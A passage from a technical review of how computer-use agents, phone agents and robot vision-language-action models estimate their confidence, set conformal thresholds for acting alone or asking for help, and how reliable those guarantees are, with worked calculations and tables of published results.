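Because a click can land on any pixel, *SafeGround* gives each click an uncertainty score instead of narrowing a short list of options. It then sets a threshold that limits the share of wrong clicks among those the agent makes without asking a person.

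The program runs the model ten times on the same screenshot, with some randomness, and divides the screen into squares 14 pixels wide. It counts the clicks in each square, keeps those with more than 30% as many clicks as the fullest square, and joins neighbouring squares into regions. Each region's score *S* is the average share of clicks per square. Dividing each score by the total of all the scores gives the regions' shares, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on.

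Suppose seven clicks land in one square on "Cancel order" and three in one square on "Cancel item". The program computes three measures of spread:

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity between the top two regions | 1 − (*S*₁ − *S*₂)/*S*₁ | 0.43 |
| Entropy, scaled so that the maximum is 1 | −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ / ln *M*, for *M* regions | 0.88 |
| Lack of concentration | 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ² | 0.42 |

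The combined score is about 0.51, with a weight of 0.6 on the lack of concentration and 0.2 on each of the other two. If all ten clicks had landed in one square, the score would be 0.02. The agent proposes one of the ten clicks, picked at random.

The small squares let the program separate buttons that are only 45 pixels apart, which a 50-pixel grouping would merge. But ten correct clicks on a large button may fall into squares that don't touch and look like disagreement.

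### How many clicks does a promise need?

The developer then needs a threshold for the uncertainty score. For each candidate threshold, the program counts the calibration clicks it would accept (*n*) and how many of them are wrong (*X*). The observed error rate *X*/*n* could be low by luck, so *SafeGround* uses an upper bound on the true rate, called the Clopper–Pearson bound. This is the largest error rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of *X* or fewer errors in *n* clicks. The program chooses the loosest threshold whose bound is no higher than the error rate the developer will tolerate.

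With no errors among the accepted clicks, the calculation is simple. If the true error rate is *R*, the chance that all *n* clicks are right is (1 − *R*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$R = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

After 59 accepted clicks without an error, *R* is just under 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. After 58, it is just over 5%. Getting *R* below 1% takes 299 accepted clicks without an error. If one click is wrong, getting *R* below 5% takes 93 accepted clicks instead of 59.

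These numbers count only accepted clicks. If the agent can safely accept one click in ten, the developer must label about 590 clicks to get 59 accepted ones. Most agents will also get some accepted clicks wrong. EvoCUA-8B was wrong on 2.3% of its clicks in the tenth that PACE rated highest. At that rate, a developer would need about 200 accepted clicks, from about 2,000 labelled ones, to have an even chance of supporting a guarantee that at most 5% of accepted clicks are wrong.

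A flaw in SafeGround's procedure could make its guarantee too optimistic. The procedure tries every uncertainty score in the calibration set as a threshold and picks the loosest one that passes. Each unsafe threshold has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes can exceed 5%. *Learn then Test* (2021), on which SafeGround builds, treats each threshold as a separate hypothesis and corrects for the number of tests.

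One correction is to test thresholds in a fixed order, from strict to loose, and stop at the first that fails. The first threshold must accept enough clicks to be able to pass, because even 20 correct clicks out of 20 are too few to guarantee an error rate of at most 5%.

Over 100 random splits of the data, the average error rate among SafeGround's accepted clicks stayed below the chosen level. This is encouraging, but the guarantee is that at least 95% of calibration sets will give a threshold that keeps the error rate within that level. The share of splits whose error rate exceeded the level would test this more directly than the average does.

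### What SafeGround could promise on ScreenSpot-Pro

The researchers tested six open models on ScreenSpot-Pro, the set of click tasks in professional software, and used a fifth of its 1,581 tasks for calibration. When the uncertainty score was above the threshold, the system deferred to Gemini 3 Pro instead of a person. The table gives each model's accuracy on its own, the AUROC of its uncertainty score, and the combined system's accuracy at two of the error levels tested.

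| Model | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Combined, at most 34% errors | Combined, at most 46% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 52.4% | 0.753 | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| Holo1.5-3B | 45.5% | 0.806 | 53.4% | 49.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.802 | 53.7% | 50.4% |
| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | 45.7% | 0.779 | 55.2% | 51.4% |
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | 40.8% | 0.816 | 55.2% | 53.0% |
| GTA1-7B | 46.9% | 0.634 | not possible | 53.1% |

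The strictest level in the paper's table allows up to 34% of accepted clicks to be wrong. Given the time the shop loses by asking, acting on clicks that are right 66% of the time is worthwhile only if a mistake wastes about 6 minutes or less. For GTA1-7B, no threshold could guarantee an error rate below 46%, compared with an error rate of 53% without a threshold.

GTA1-7B is more accurate than four of the other models, but its score is the worst at separating right clicks from wrong ones. If a score had no relation to correctness, every threshold would accept the same share of wrong clicks, so no threshold could guarantee an error rate much below 53% for an agent that is wrong 53% of the time. The calibration step would correctly find that no threshold met a 5% limit, and the agent would have to ask about every click, which is safe but saves the user little or no work.

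More calibration data can bring the upper bound closer to the true error rate, but only a better uncertainty score or a more accurate agent can lower the true rate. A high AUROC may not be enough either, because a strict guarantee depends on the clicks with the lowest uncertainty. If an agent often makes the same wrong click all ten times, those mistakes get the lowest possible score and no threshold can remove them.

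The gains from deferring to Gemini may also depend on its unusually low score here. Gemini was right on only 53.3% of the tasks, compared with 72.7% in *POINTS-GUI-G*, perhaps because the prompt asked for pixel coordinates instead of its usual scale. If Gemini were right 72.7% of the time, keeping clicks that are right about 66% of the time would probably make the system less accurate than Gemini alone.

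### An average over many actions

All these guarantees apply to averages. Suppose 90% of the clicks an agent makes alone are on shopping pages, where 2% are wrong, and 10% are in spreadsheets, where 20% are wrong. The overall error rate is 3.8%, which is within a 5% limit despite the high error rate in spreadsheets. A separate threshold for each kind of software would fix this, but each would need at least 59 accepted clicks of its own. No method of this kind can guarantee that the next click has at most a 5% chance of being wrong.

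It also matters which actions the average includes. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines risk as the average of a loss that the developer chooses, and a missed answer is only one possible loss. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, count harmful actions by phone agents. A trained model estimates how risky each proposed action is, and the agent carries it out only if the estimate is below a threshold. If it isn't, a second model decides whether to ask the user to confirm, have the agent reconsider, or abort. With *n* calibration actions, they choose the highest threshold for which

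$$\frac{(\text{harmful actions carried out}) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The denominator includes actions the agent did not carry out. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and carries out 100, 10 of which are harmful, the rate is about 1% by this measure, but 10% of the actions it carried out were harmful. Feng and colleagues say a 1% limit means that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but their formula doesn't guarantee that. SafeGround does limit the share among accepted actions.

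### Updates and new applications

The proofs assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set or, more precisely, that the old and new cases are exchangeable, so shuffling them together would not change their probabilities. If a shop redesigns its order page, or a user opens an application that wasn't in the calibration set, this condition fails and the proof no longer guarantees a maximum error rate. Even within one benchmark, the error rate can be higher than promised. Kumar and colleagues drew circles meant to contain Gemini's target 95% of the time, but the circles contained it 92.6% of the time.

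Feng and colleagues propose weighting the calibration examples to match the applications the agent now uses. An application's weight is its share of current use divided by its share of the calibration set, with limits to prevent extreme values. If the agent with the spreadsheet problem starts to split its clicks equally between shopping and spreadsheets, its error rate rises from 3.8% to 11%. With weights of about 0.56 for shopping clicks and 5 for spreadsheet clicks, the weighted error rate on the calibration set would also be 11%, and the method would choose a stricter threshold. The same approach can adjust for language, device or operating system version.

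Weighting needs examples from every application, so it can't help with an entirely new one. It also can't detect an update that changes a familiar application's pages without changing how often people use it. In either case, the developer has to label new clicks and calibrate again. Each new calibration set may, by chance, produce a threshold that lets the error rate exceed the guaranteed maximum. If each of twelve monthly thresholds has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does within the year is 46%.

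### Tasks with several steps

A guarantee about single steps is much weaker for a whole task. If the set contains the right action 90% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, it contains the right action at every step of a ten-step task only 35% of the time. In reality the steps depend on each other, because each action changes what the agent sees next, so a developer can't treat them as separate calibration examples.

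Ren, Dixit and colleagues solve this by treating a whole task as one example. Its score comes from the step where the model gave the right action the lowest probability. If the threshold keeps the right action in the set at that step, it does so at every other step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. In the calibration tasks, every step follows correct earlier steps. This is also true when the robot is running, as long as the sets contain the right action and the person answers correctly, so asking for help doesn't undermine the guarantee.

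*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that follow written directions through photographs of real buildings. It also divides each action's nonconformity score by 2 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely action at that step. This loosens the threshold when no action is clearly the most likely. With a threshold of 0.6, the set keeps actions with a probability of at least 0.34 when *p* is 0.9, and at least 0.04 when *p* is 0.4.

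One agent, DUET, was calibrated on single steps with the target that its sets of candidate actions contain the right action 90% of the time. In new buildings, they contained it at 85.4% of steps. Calibrating on whole routes raised this to 96.5%, but the average set grew from 2.6 actions to 6.7. Some of the shortfall may be due to the change of buildings rather than to the dependence between steps.

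When the calibration and test routes were random samples from the same pool, the guarantee for whole routes held almost exactly. When the test routes were in new buildings, five of the six combinations of agent and dataset failed to meet it.

Feliren and colleagues also simulated asking for help. Without help, DUET completed 71.2% of routes. When it could ask for the right action if more than eight actions remained, it asked 32.3% of the time and completed 91.1% of routes. Lowering the threshold to one raised these figures to 68.7% and 98.8%. The helper was a program that had complete information about the building and never made mistakes. Its answers also took DUET to places it would not have reached alone, so the guarantee, which the researchers calibrated on routes without help, doesn't cover these runs.

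## Does confidence stay reliable over a task of many steps?

An agent that is right on nearly every step can still fail most long tasks. If each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the agent can't repair a mistake, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. The chance of completing a 50-step task is then 61% if each step is right 99% of the time, and 8% if each is right 95% of the time. To complete 90% of 50-step tasks, the agent would have to be right on about 99.8% of steps.

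Agents can repair some mistakes, for example by going back after opening the wrong page. If an agent is right on 95% of steps and repairs four out of five mistakes, only 1% of its steps leave an unrepaired mistake. Its success rate over 50 steps is then 61%, compared with 8% without repairs.

Mistakes also tend to cluster, because an agent that has misunderstood the request may take one wrong step after another. An agent that gets 95% of steps right makes 2.5 mistakes on average in a 50-step task. If every task contains two or three mistakes that the agent can't repair, every task fails. But if all the mistakes occur in the 5% of tasks that the agent misunderstood from the start, the other 95% succeed.

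A developer therefore can't get the chance of finishing a task by multiplying the confidences in its steps, even if each of them is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues, in their survey of uncertainty in language-model agents, prove this with a coin. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if the coin lands heads. A confidence of 0.5 in each step is calibrated, and the product is 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If the second step succeeds only on tails, the product is still 0.25, but the task always fails. For any two steps with success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂,

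$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2),$$

where *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are 1 for success and 0 for failure. The covariance is +0.25 in the first case and −0.25 in the second, and the confidence scores for the separate steps give no information about it.

### Confidence in a step and confidence in the task

A model can be unsure of an action that hardly matters. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, give the example of a robot that moves its empty gripper towards an object. If the people who demonstrated the task opened and closed the gripper at random on the way, the robot's model learns to be uncertain about whether to open or close it, though either choice is fine. An agent can also be rightly confident about every remaining click even though it has already cancelled the wrong order.

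Lin and colleagues argue that, to decide whether to ask, an agent needs to know how much an intervention now would improve the outcome. Even an accurate estimate of the task's chance of success isn't enough. For example, once a shop has irreversibly cancelled the wrong order, the chance of success is close to zero, but asking a person can no longer help.

Lin and colleagues also propose measuring calibration separately at checkpoints along a task. Suppose an agent states 50% confidence at step 5 in each of 100 tasks, 70 of which succeed, and at step 40 in each of another 100, 30 of which succeed. The agent is underconfident at step 5 and overconfident at step 40, but pooling the results makes it look perfectly calibrated because 100 of the 200 tasks succeed.

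They found this kind of late overconfidence in real runs by four models with budgets of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. One likely reason is that agents finish easy tasks quickly, so the tasks still running at step 40 are mostly hard. An agent whose confidence stays the same becomes more overconfident as the easy tasks drop out. These results concern language-model agents in general, and agents that work from screenshots may behave differently.

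### Robots and the first calibration study

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM with further training to control a robot. It takes a camera image and an instruction and produces small movements of the robot's arm. OpenVLA, an open model, represents each movement as seven tokens: three for position, three for rotation and one for opening or closing the gripper. VLAs generally can't answer questions about their own confidence, so researchers use internal signals to estimate it.

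In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) made the first systematic study of how well such signals match a robot's success. They averaged the probabilities of the seven tokens the model chose and treated the average as the chance that the whole task would succeed. They measured this before the robot moved, when stopping it is safest. They ran 500 trials on each of three sets of simulated tasks from LIBERO, a robot manipulation benchmark.

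Because the wording of an instruction can affect these probabilities, Zollo and Zemel also tried a prompt ensemble. They had GPT-4o-mini write 20 paraphrases of each instruction, such as "lift" for "pick up", and averaged the tested model's confidence over all of them. The last column of the table gives the Brier score of a forecast that assigns the overall success rate to every trial.

| Task set | Success rate | ECE, one prompt | ECE, ensemble | Brier, one prompt | Brier, ensemble | Brier, success rate only |
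|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.052 | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
| Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.039 | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 | 0.115 | 0.207 | 0.197 | 0.183 |

The ensemble reduced calibration error by more than 20% on average. But using the success rate as the confidence for every trial would have done about as well on one set and better on the other two. The ensemble brought average confidence closer to the average success rate, though its scores were little help in predicting which trials would fail.

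Zollo and Zemel also found that the seven parts of a movement are calibrated differently, with ECE varying by up to a factor of five. Demonstrations nearly always include opening or closing the gripper, for example, but seldom some of the wrist rotations. They therefore fitted a separate Platt scaling to each part and averaged the results:

$$\hat c = \frac{1}{7} \sum_{d=1}^{7} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_d\, p_d + b_d)}},$$

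where *p*_d is the probability of the chosen token for part *d*. This action-wise Platt scaling reduced ECE by over 20% in some cases compared with ordinary Platt scaling. Unlike ordinary Platt scaling, it can also change the order of the trials, because it can give more weight to the parts that best predict success.

Calibration improved sharply until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or got worse again. The gap in confidence between successful and failed trials also tended to be widest around the middle. Zollo and Zemel suggest letting the robot start while it is still safely away from any object, and checking its confidence just before contact. In one trial, where a robot had to put a wine bottle on a rack, its confidence began low but recovered, and the robot succeeded. In another, confidence also began low and rose, but it fell sharply after 40% of the trial, before the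 robot knocked the bottle over.

However, the halfway point is hard to use in practice because it can't be identified until the trial ends. A successful LIBERO trial ends when the robot completes the task, while a failed one runs until a time limit. If success takes 150 steps and the limit is 300, halfway is step 75 in a successful trial and step 150 in a failed one. Comparing trials at these different steps may also make failures look easier to detect than they are.

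### Learning from later predictions

The obvious way to predict success from action probabilities is to train a small model on completed trials, using the final outcome as the target at every step. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use temporal-difference learning instead, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The target at each step is the model's own prediction at the next step, and only the last prediction has the outcome as its target. With *h*_t as everything observed up to step *t*, *f* as the predicted chance of success and *Y* as the outcome, the loss for a trial of *T* steps is

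$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big(f(h_t) - f(h_{t+1})\big)^2 + \big(f(h_T) - Y\big)^2.$$

Training holds the later prediction in each pair fixed, so information flows backwards from the outcome.

Suppose a robot approaches a bottle in an unusual way, grips it well and then drops it. Training on outcomes alone sets the target for the robot's confidence during the approach to 0. Temporal-difference training instead uses the confidence predicted after the grip as the target, which is about 0.8 if eight in ten trials with a good grip succeed. One unlucky drop therefore has less effect on the robot's confidence in the approach.

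As with single answers, the Brier score at each step is lowest when the prediction equals the true chance of success. For tasks that end in success or failure, reinforcement learning researchers call this chance the value function and have long had ways to estimate it.

The table shows results on tasks that were not in the training data. The predictors' only input was the action probabilities. WidowX and Franka are real robot arms.

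| Model and setting | AUROC, raw average | AUROC, trained on outcomes | AUROC, temporal difference | Brier, trained on outcomes | Brier, temporal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.206 | 0.197 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.344 | 0.192 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.152 | 0.107 |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.158 | 0.141 |
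| π₀-FAST, Franka | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.243 | 0.228 |

The raw average of the action probabilities was no better than guessing, which fits the weak Brier scores in Zollo and Zemel's study. Training on outcomes made the same probabilities useful in most settings, and temporal-difference learning improved the Brier score in all five settings. However, the predictors trained on outcomes used cross-entropy loss instead of squared error, which may explain part of that improvement.

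On the Franka arm, the best predictor in the table had a Brier score of 0.228. This is only slightly better than the 0.25 from stating 50% every time, since half of the trials succeeded. Using the model's hidden states improved the Brier score to 0.215 and the AUROC to 0.68. On LIBERO, however, hidden states gave worse Brier scores than action probabilities for OpenVLA and π₀-FAST.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also use conformal prediction to set a threshold for stopping the robot. Their guarantee limits how often the robot stops during a trial that would have succeeded. It doesn't cover the share of failures the robot will catch.

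### Measuring how familiar a situation is

Many newer VLAs produce smooth, continuous movements through a method called flow matching, so they have no token probabilities from which to estimate confidence. For these models, *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses successful demonstrations to estimate how familiar the robot's situation is.

They assign a random list of +1s and −1s, like a series of coin flips, to every step of every demonstration. A small network then learns to predict the list from the VLA's hidden states, the position of the arm and the step number. If a situation occurs only once, the network can learn its list exactly. If a similar situation occurs 100 times with 100 different lists, the best prediction is their average, which is close to zero. With *d* coin flips in each list and *n* occurrences, the prediction *q* satisfies on average

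$$\frac{1}{d}\lVert q \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n}.$$

A large prediction means the situation is unfamiliar. The step number matters because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the robot should have lifted something. VLAConf combines the scores so far and turns them into a probability with Platt scaling, fitted on both successful and failed trials.

Huang and colleagues compared it with three other predictors on π₀.₅, a flow-matching model, during simulated LIBERO tasks.

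| Predictor | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate only | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| DeepSVDD, another measure of familiarity | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.571 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

The constant forecast had the best ECE even though it could not help find failures. VLAConf ranked the trials best despite having the worst ECE. On another model, OpenVLA-OFT, the prompt ensemble also had a lower ECE than VLAConf (0.028 against 0.119) but a worse Brier score (0.165 against 0.107). The ensemble took about 713 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 65 for VLAConf.

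Some of VLAConf's advantage may come from using the step number. Huang and colleagues took these measurements halfway through each trial. If that means half of the trial's own length, the step number at that point is higher in failed trials, because they run longer, and VLAConf can use it to predict failure. Without the step number, its Brier score on π₀.₅ was 0.088, not much better than the constant forecast.

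The method also looks weaker on a real robot. Over 151 trials, its Brier score was 0.053 for placing a cup on a table, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Using each task's success rate as the confidence for every trial would have given lower, and therefore better, scores of 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. By this measure, the signal added nothing beyond the success rates, although Huang and colleagues describe it as informative on physical trials.

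### Retraining the robot's model

Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, changes the VLA itself so that its action probabilities become a warning of failure. The training pairs a moment from a successful attempt with one from a failed attempt at the same task, at nearly the same fraction of the trial. With *c*⁺ and *c*⁻ as the average token probabilities at those two moments, the loss is

$$\big[\max(0,\; 0.2 - c^+ + c^-)\big]^2.$$

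If the successful attempt scores 0.70 and the failed one scores 0.65, the loss is 0.0225. The loss falls to zero once the successful attempt scores at least 0.2 higher. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, it trains the model to rank the attempts correctly but doesn't make the scores accurate probabilities.

Godwin tested OpenVLA on 100 simulated LIBERO trials not used in training and measured confidence after 130 and 260 steps. Unlike a halfway point, these fixed times don't depend on a trial's length, which can reveal its outcome. AUROC, averaged over the two times and three training runs, rose from 0.449 to 0.739.

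The robot's success rate fell slightly after training, from 58 of the 100 trials to an average of 55 across the three retrained versions, which succeeded in 58, 54 and 53. Godwin suggests, without testing it, that the training may have made good early actions less likely because they belonged to attempts that later failed.

A linear classifier on the original model's hidden states is much simpler than CalVLA and may do as well. It reached an AUROC of 0.644 without changing the robot's behaviour. CalVLA scored 0.096 higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.011 to 0.202, so Godwin calls the comparison unresolved. On the 50 trials used to choose between versions, the classifier scored higher, with 0.703 against CalVLA's 0.630. A developer who needs the robot to keep its current success rate has good reason to try the classifier first.

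### Search results and error messages

Computer agents also receive information from tools, and the kind of tool seems to affect their confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text-only agents built on Qwen2.5-3B. The agents answered factual questions with a search tool, or mathematical ones by writing and running code. The paper compared stated confidence on the questions that the model got wrong under all three conditions: without tools, with a prompt to use them, and after reinforcement learning to use them.

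| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025, code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500, code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the agents more confident in wrong answers, and code made them less confident. Xuan and colleagues argue that this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't answer the question. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject, because the agents had code only for the mathematical questions. Even the agents trained to use code were about 87–89% confident when they were wrong.

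A screenshot is probably more like a search result than an error message. If the agent in the shop cancels the whole order instead of one item, it sees a normal page confirming a cancellation. If it takes that page as proof of success, it will become more confident after its mistake. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment on agents that use a screen.

Training improved the search agents' calibration, but the RLCR reward caused a new problem. In this setting it cut the 3B model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 43.1% to 22.3%, although it gave the lowest ECE. Under that reward, a right answer stated with zero confidence earns 0, the same as a wrong answer stated with zero confidence. Xuan and colleagues' alternative keeps the two apart. With *q* as the stated confidence, the reward is

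$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\big(1 - (1-q)^2\big) & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is *pβ*₁/(*pβ*₁ + (1 − *p*)*β*₂), which equals *p* only if the two weights are equal. This reward raised accuracy slightly, to 45.5%, and reduced ECE from 0.528 to 0.303, which still left the agent badly overconfident.

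### Judging a finished task from its last screenshot

A developer can also have a second model check the result. In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) gave five VLMs the instruction and the final screenshot, and asked them whether the agent had completed the task and how confident they were. The benchmarks' own success checks served as the correct answers. The table gives accuracy, then the Brier score.

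| Judge | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91%, 0.058 | 71%, 0.091 | 77%, 0.074 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89%, 0.063 | 75%, 0.099 | 79%, 0.081 |
| InternVL-2-8B | 85%, 0.097 | 69%, 0.142 | 72%, 0.118 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 82%, 0.112 | 66%, 0.159 | 68%, 0.134 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87%, 0.105 | 68%, 0.167 | 73%, 0.141 |

The Brier scores of the two commercial models look too good for their accuracy. GPT-4o was wrong on 29% of the Windows tasks. If it always gave the verdict it considered more likely, each mistake has a squared error of at least 0.25, so mistakes alone contribute at least 0.073 to its Brier score of 0.091. To reach that score, GPT-4o would have to be nearly certain whenever it was right and no more than about 56% confident, on average, when it was wrong. No model in the other studies of stated confidence comes close to that, so a developer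 should check these figures before relying on them.

The judges also disagreed with each other. Sumyk and Kosovan measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa between GPT-4o and Claude was 0.76 on macOS, 0.71 on Linux and 0.66 on Windows. Pairs that included an open model scored between 0.54 and 0.69.

Agreement between the judges doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. If GPT-4o and Claude each judged about half the Windows tasks complete, a kappa of 0.66 means they agreed on 83% of all the tasks. Given their accuracies, both were right on about 64.5% of tasks and both wrong on 18.5%, so when they agreed, they were wrong more than a fifth of the time.

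Some of these mistakes are unavoidable when a judge sees only the last screenshot, which may not show whether the agent saved a file or changed a setting. The judges are models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones are probably more accurate, but they would still need earlier screenshots or the files themselves to check such actions.

### Running the same task again

An agent can fail at a task it has completed before, so past success is not necessarily a safer guide than a confidence score. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having agents repeat the same OSWorld tasks. In ten attempts at each task, an agent using GPT-5 solved about 36% of the tasks every time and another 42% only some of the time.

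In a separate comparison, three agents attempted each task three times. The last column follows from the other two.

| Model | Success in a single run | Success in all three runs | After one success, at least one failure in the next two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 21% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 30% |

The chance that the next run fails is between half the value in the last column and the full value, which gives 6–13% for Claude, 11–21% for GPT-5 and 15–30% for Kimi. So even a success on the identical task would not justify the 96% confidence the agent in the shop needs before it acts alone.

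Turning off the randomness in the models' output did not solve the problem. It raised the share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Small changes on the screen can still lead an agent to act differently. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop for two of the three runs, Claude's share fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

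Clearer instructions helped more. The researchers rewrote each task to include details that the benchmark checked but the original wording left out, such as an exact file name. GPT-5's share of tasks with three successes rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, Claude's from 61.2% to 67.3% and Kimi's from 35.7% to 38.2%. So some failures that look random come from unclear requests, which the agent could have cleared up by asking.

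## Do agents that ask when unsure do better?

Several teams have built agents that can stop and get help, and the largest reported gain is for a phone agent. In *OS-Kairos*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained the agent to rate its confidence in each action from 1 to 5 and to get help when the rating was below 4. It completed 88.20% of the test tasks, compared with 14.29% for OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, the agent they started from, working without help.

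To create the training data, the base agent worked through 1,000 instructions on real phones, made deliberately hard with vague requests, pop-ups and missing permissions. At each step a critic model, GPT-4o, chose its own action and then rated the agent's from 1 (can't achieve the goal) to 5 (certain to). The phone carried out the agent's action if it was rated 5, and otherwise carried out GPT-4o's so that the run could continue. In one example, the agent scrolled when it should have tapped a filter button, so the phone carried out GPT-4o's tap instead. After checking the data, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the agent to write its action followed by the score, so the agent learned its stated confidence from GPT-4o's ratings.

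### Who supplied the help?

In the main test, whenever OS-Kairos asked for help, the evaluation program used the recorded correct action. Another test used 50 tasks on real phones, with either GPT-4o or a person as the helper.

| Test | Agent | Helper | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded tasks | Base agent | none | 14.29% |
| Recorded tasks | Base agent, fine-tuned on the same data | none | 55.90% |
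| Recorded tasks | OS-Kairos | answer key | 88.20% |
| Real phones | Base agent | none | 26% |
| Real phones | GPT-4o | none | 36% |
| Real phones | OS-Kairos | GPT-4o | 32% |
| Real phones | OS-Kairos | a person | 70% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the base agent's success rate to 55.90% without any help. A developer who has this training data therefore gains 32 points from OS-Kairos, rather than the 74 points measured against the base agent before fine-tuning.

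The quality of the helper also matters a great deal. On real phones, help from a person added 22 completed tasks out of 50, while help from GPT-4o added only three, which could easily be chance. In a pilot test on 350 of the hard instructions, an agent that GPT-4o assisted at every step completed 62%, so occasional help from an answer key can work better than constant help from a fallible helper.

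Clicks were scored leniently for all the agents. A click counted as right if it landed within 14% of the screen's width of the recorded click, or about 150 pixels on a phone 1,080 pixels wide. A click on "Cancel item" could therefore count as right when the recorded click was on "Cancel order".

### How often did it ask?

Cheng and colleagues don't report how often OS-Kairos asked, but three of their figures allow an estimate. Its decision to ask or act agreed with the critic's scores on 86.87% of steps, its "intervention precision" was 70.75%, and its "autonomous precision" was 96.44%. The paper's text describes intervention precision as the share of the agent's questions that were needed, which would mean it asked on about 37% of steps. The formula in the appendix gives the share of needed questions that the agent asked, which would mean it asked on about 29%.

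The test tasks average about five steps, so the helper supplied one and a half to two of them, which is a lot to leave to a person who could do the whole task in five. The paper doesn't report how much time people spent helping. Its efficiency measure compares the number of steps in a run with the number a person would need, and a step counts the same whether the agent or the helper performs it.

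A high success rate can reflect asking at the right times or just getting a lot of help. Task success rose as the researchers raised the threshold from 0 to 5, but this would happen even if the scores were random numbers, because with a higher threshold the agent gets more correct actions from the answer key. When Qwen-VL-Max replaced GPT-4o as the critic, the agent's decisions to ask agreed with the critic's scores only 57.63% of the time, and the agent asked more often. Yet task success was almost unchanged, at 85.71% compared with 87.71%. (The 57.63% can't be exact, because it should be a weighted average of two other figures that are both higher.)

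### The same amount of help at random steps

To separate timing from help, a researcher needs to compare the agent with one that gets the same amount of help at randomly chosen steps. Let *f* be the share of steps with help, *h* the helper's accuracy, *a* the agent's own accuracy over all steps, and *a*_ask the accuracy it would have had on the steps where it asked. If each step counts separately, the gain in accuracy is

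$$f(h - a_{\text{ask}}) = \underbrace{f(h-a)}_{\text{help at random steps}} + \underbrace{f(a-a_{\text{ask}})}_{\text{timing}}.$$

Suppose an agent is right on 80% of steps when it acts alone, asks a person on 25% of steps, and gets the right answer 98% of the time when it asks. Asking at random would raise its accuracy by 4.5 points, to 84.5%. Asking on steps where it would have been right only half the time would raise its accuracy by another 7.5 points, to 92%. Comparing the agent only with one that never asks would make its confidence look useful even if that confidence had no relation to its mistakes, because random asking also improves accuracy.

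Cheng and colleagues did not include this baseline, but their figures allow a rough estimate. On any reading of "intervention precision", OS-Kairos's questions caught about 2.5 times as many faulty steps as the same number of random questions would have. By the formula, choosing when to ask then accounts for about 60% of the gain in correct steps, and the help itself for about 40%. OS-Kairos chose when to ask much better than KnowNo did in the kitchen, where asking about random tasks would have worked equally well.

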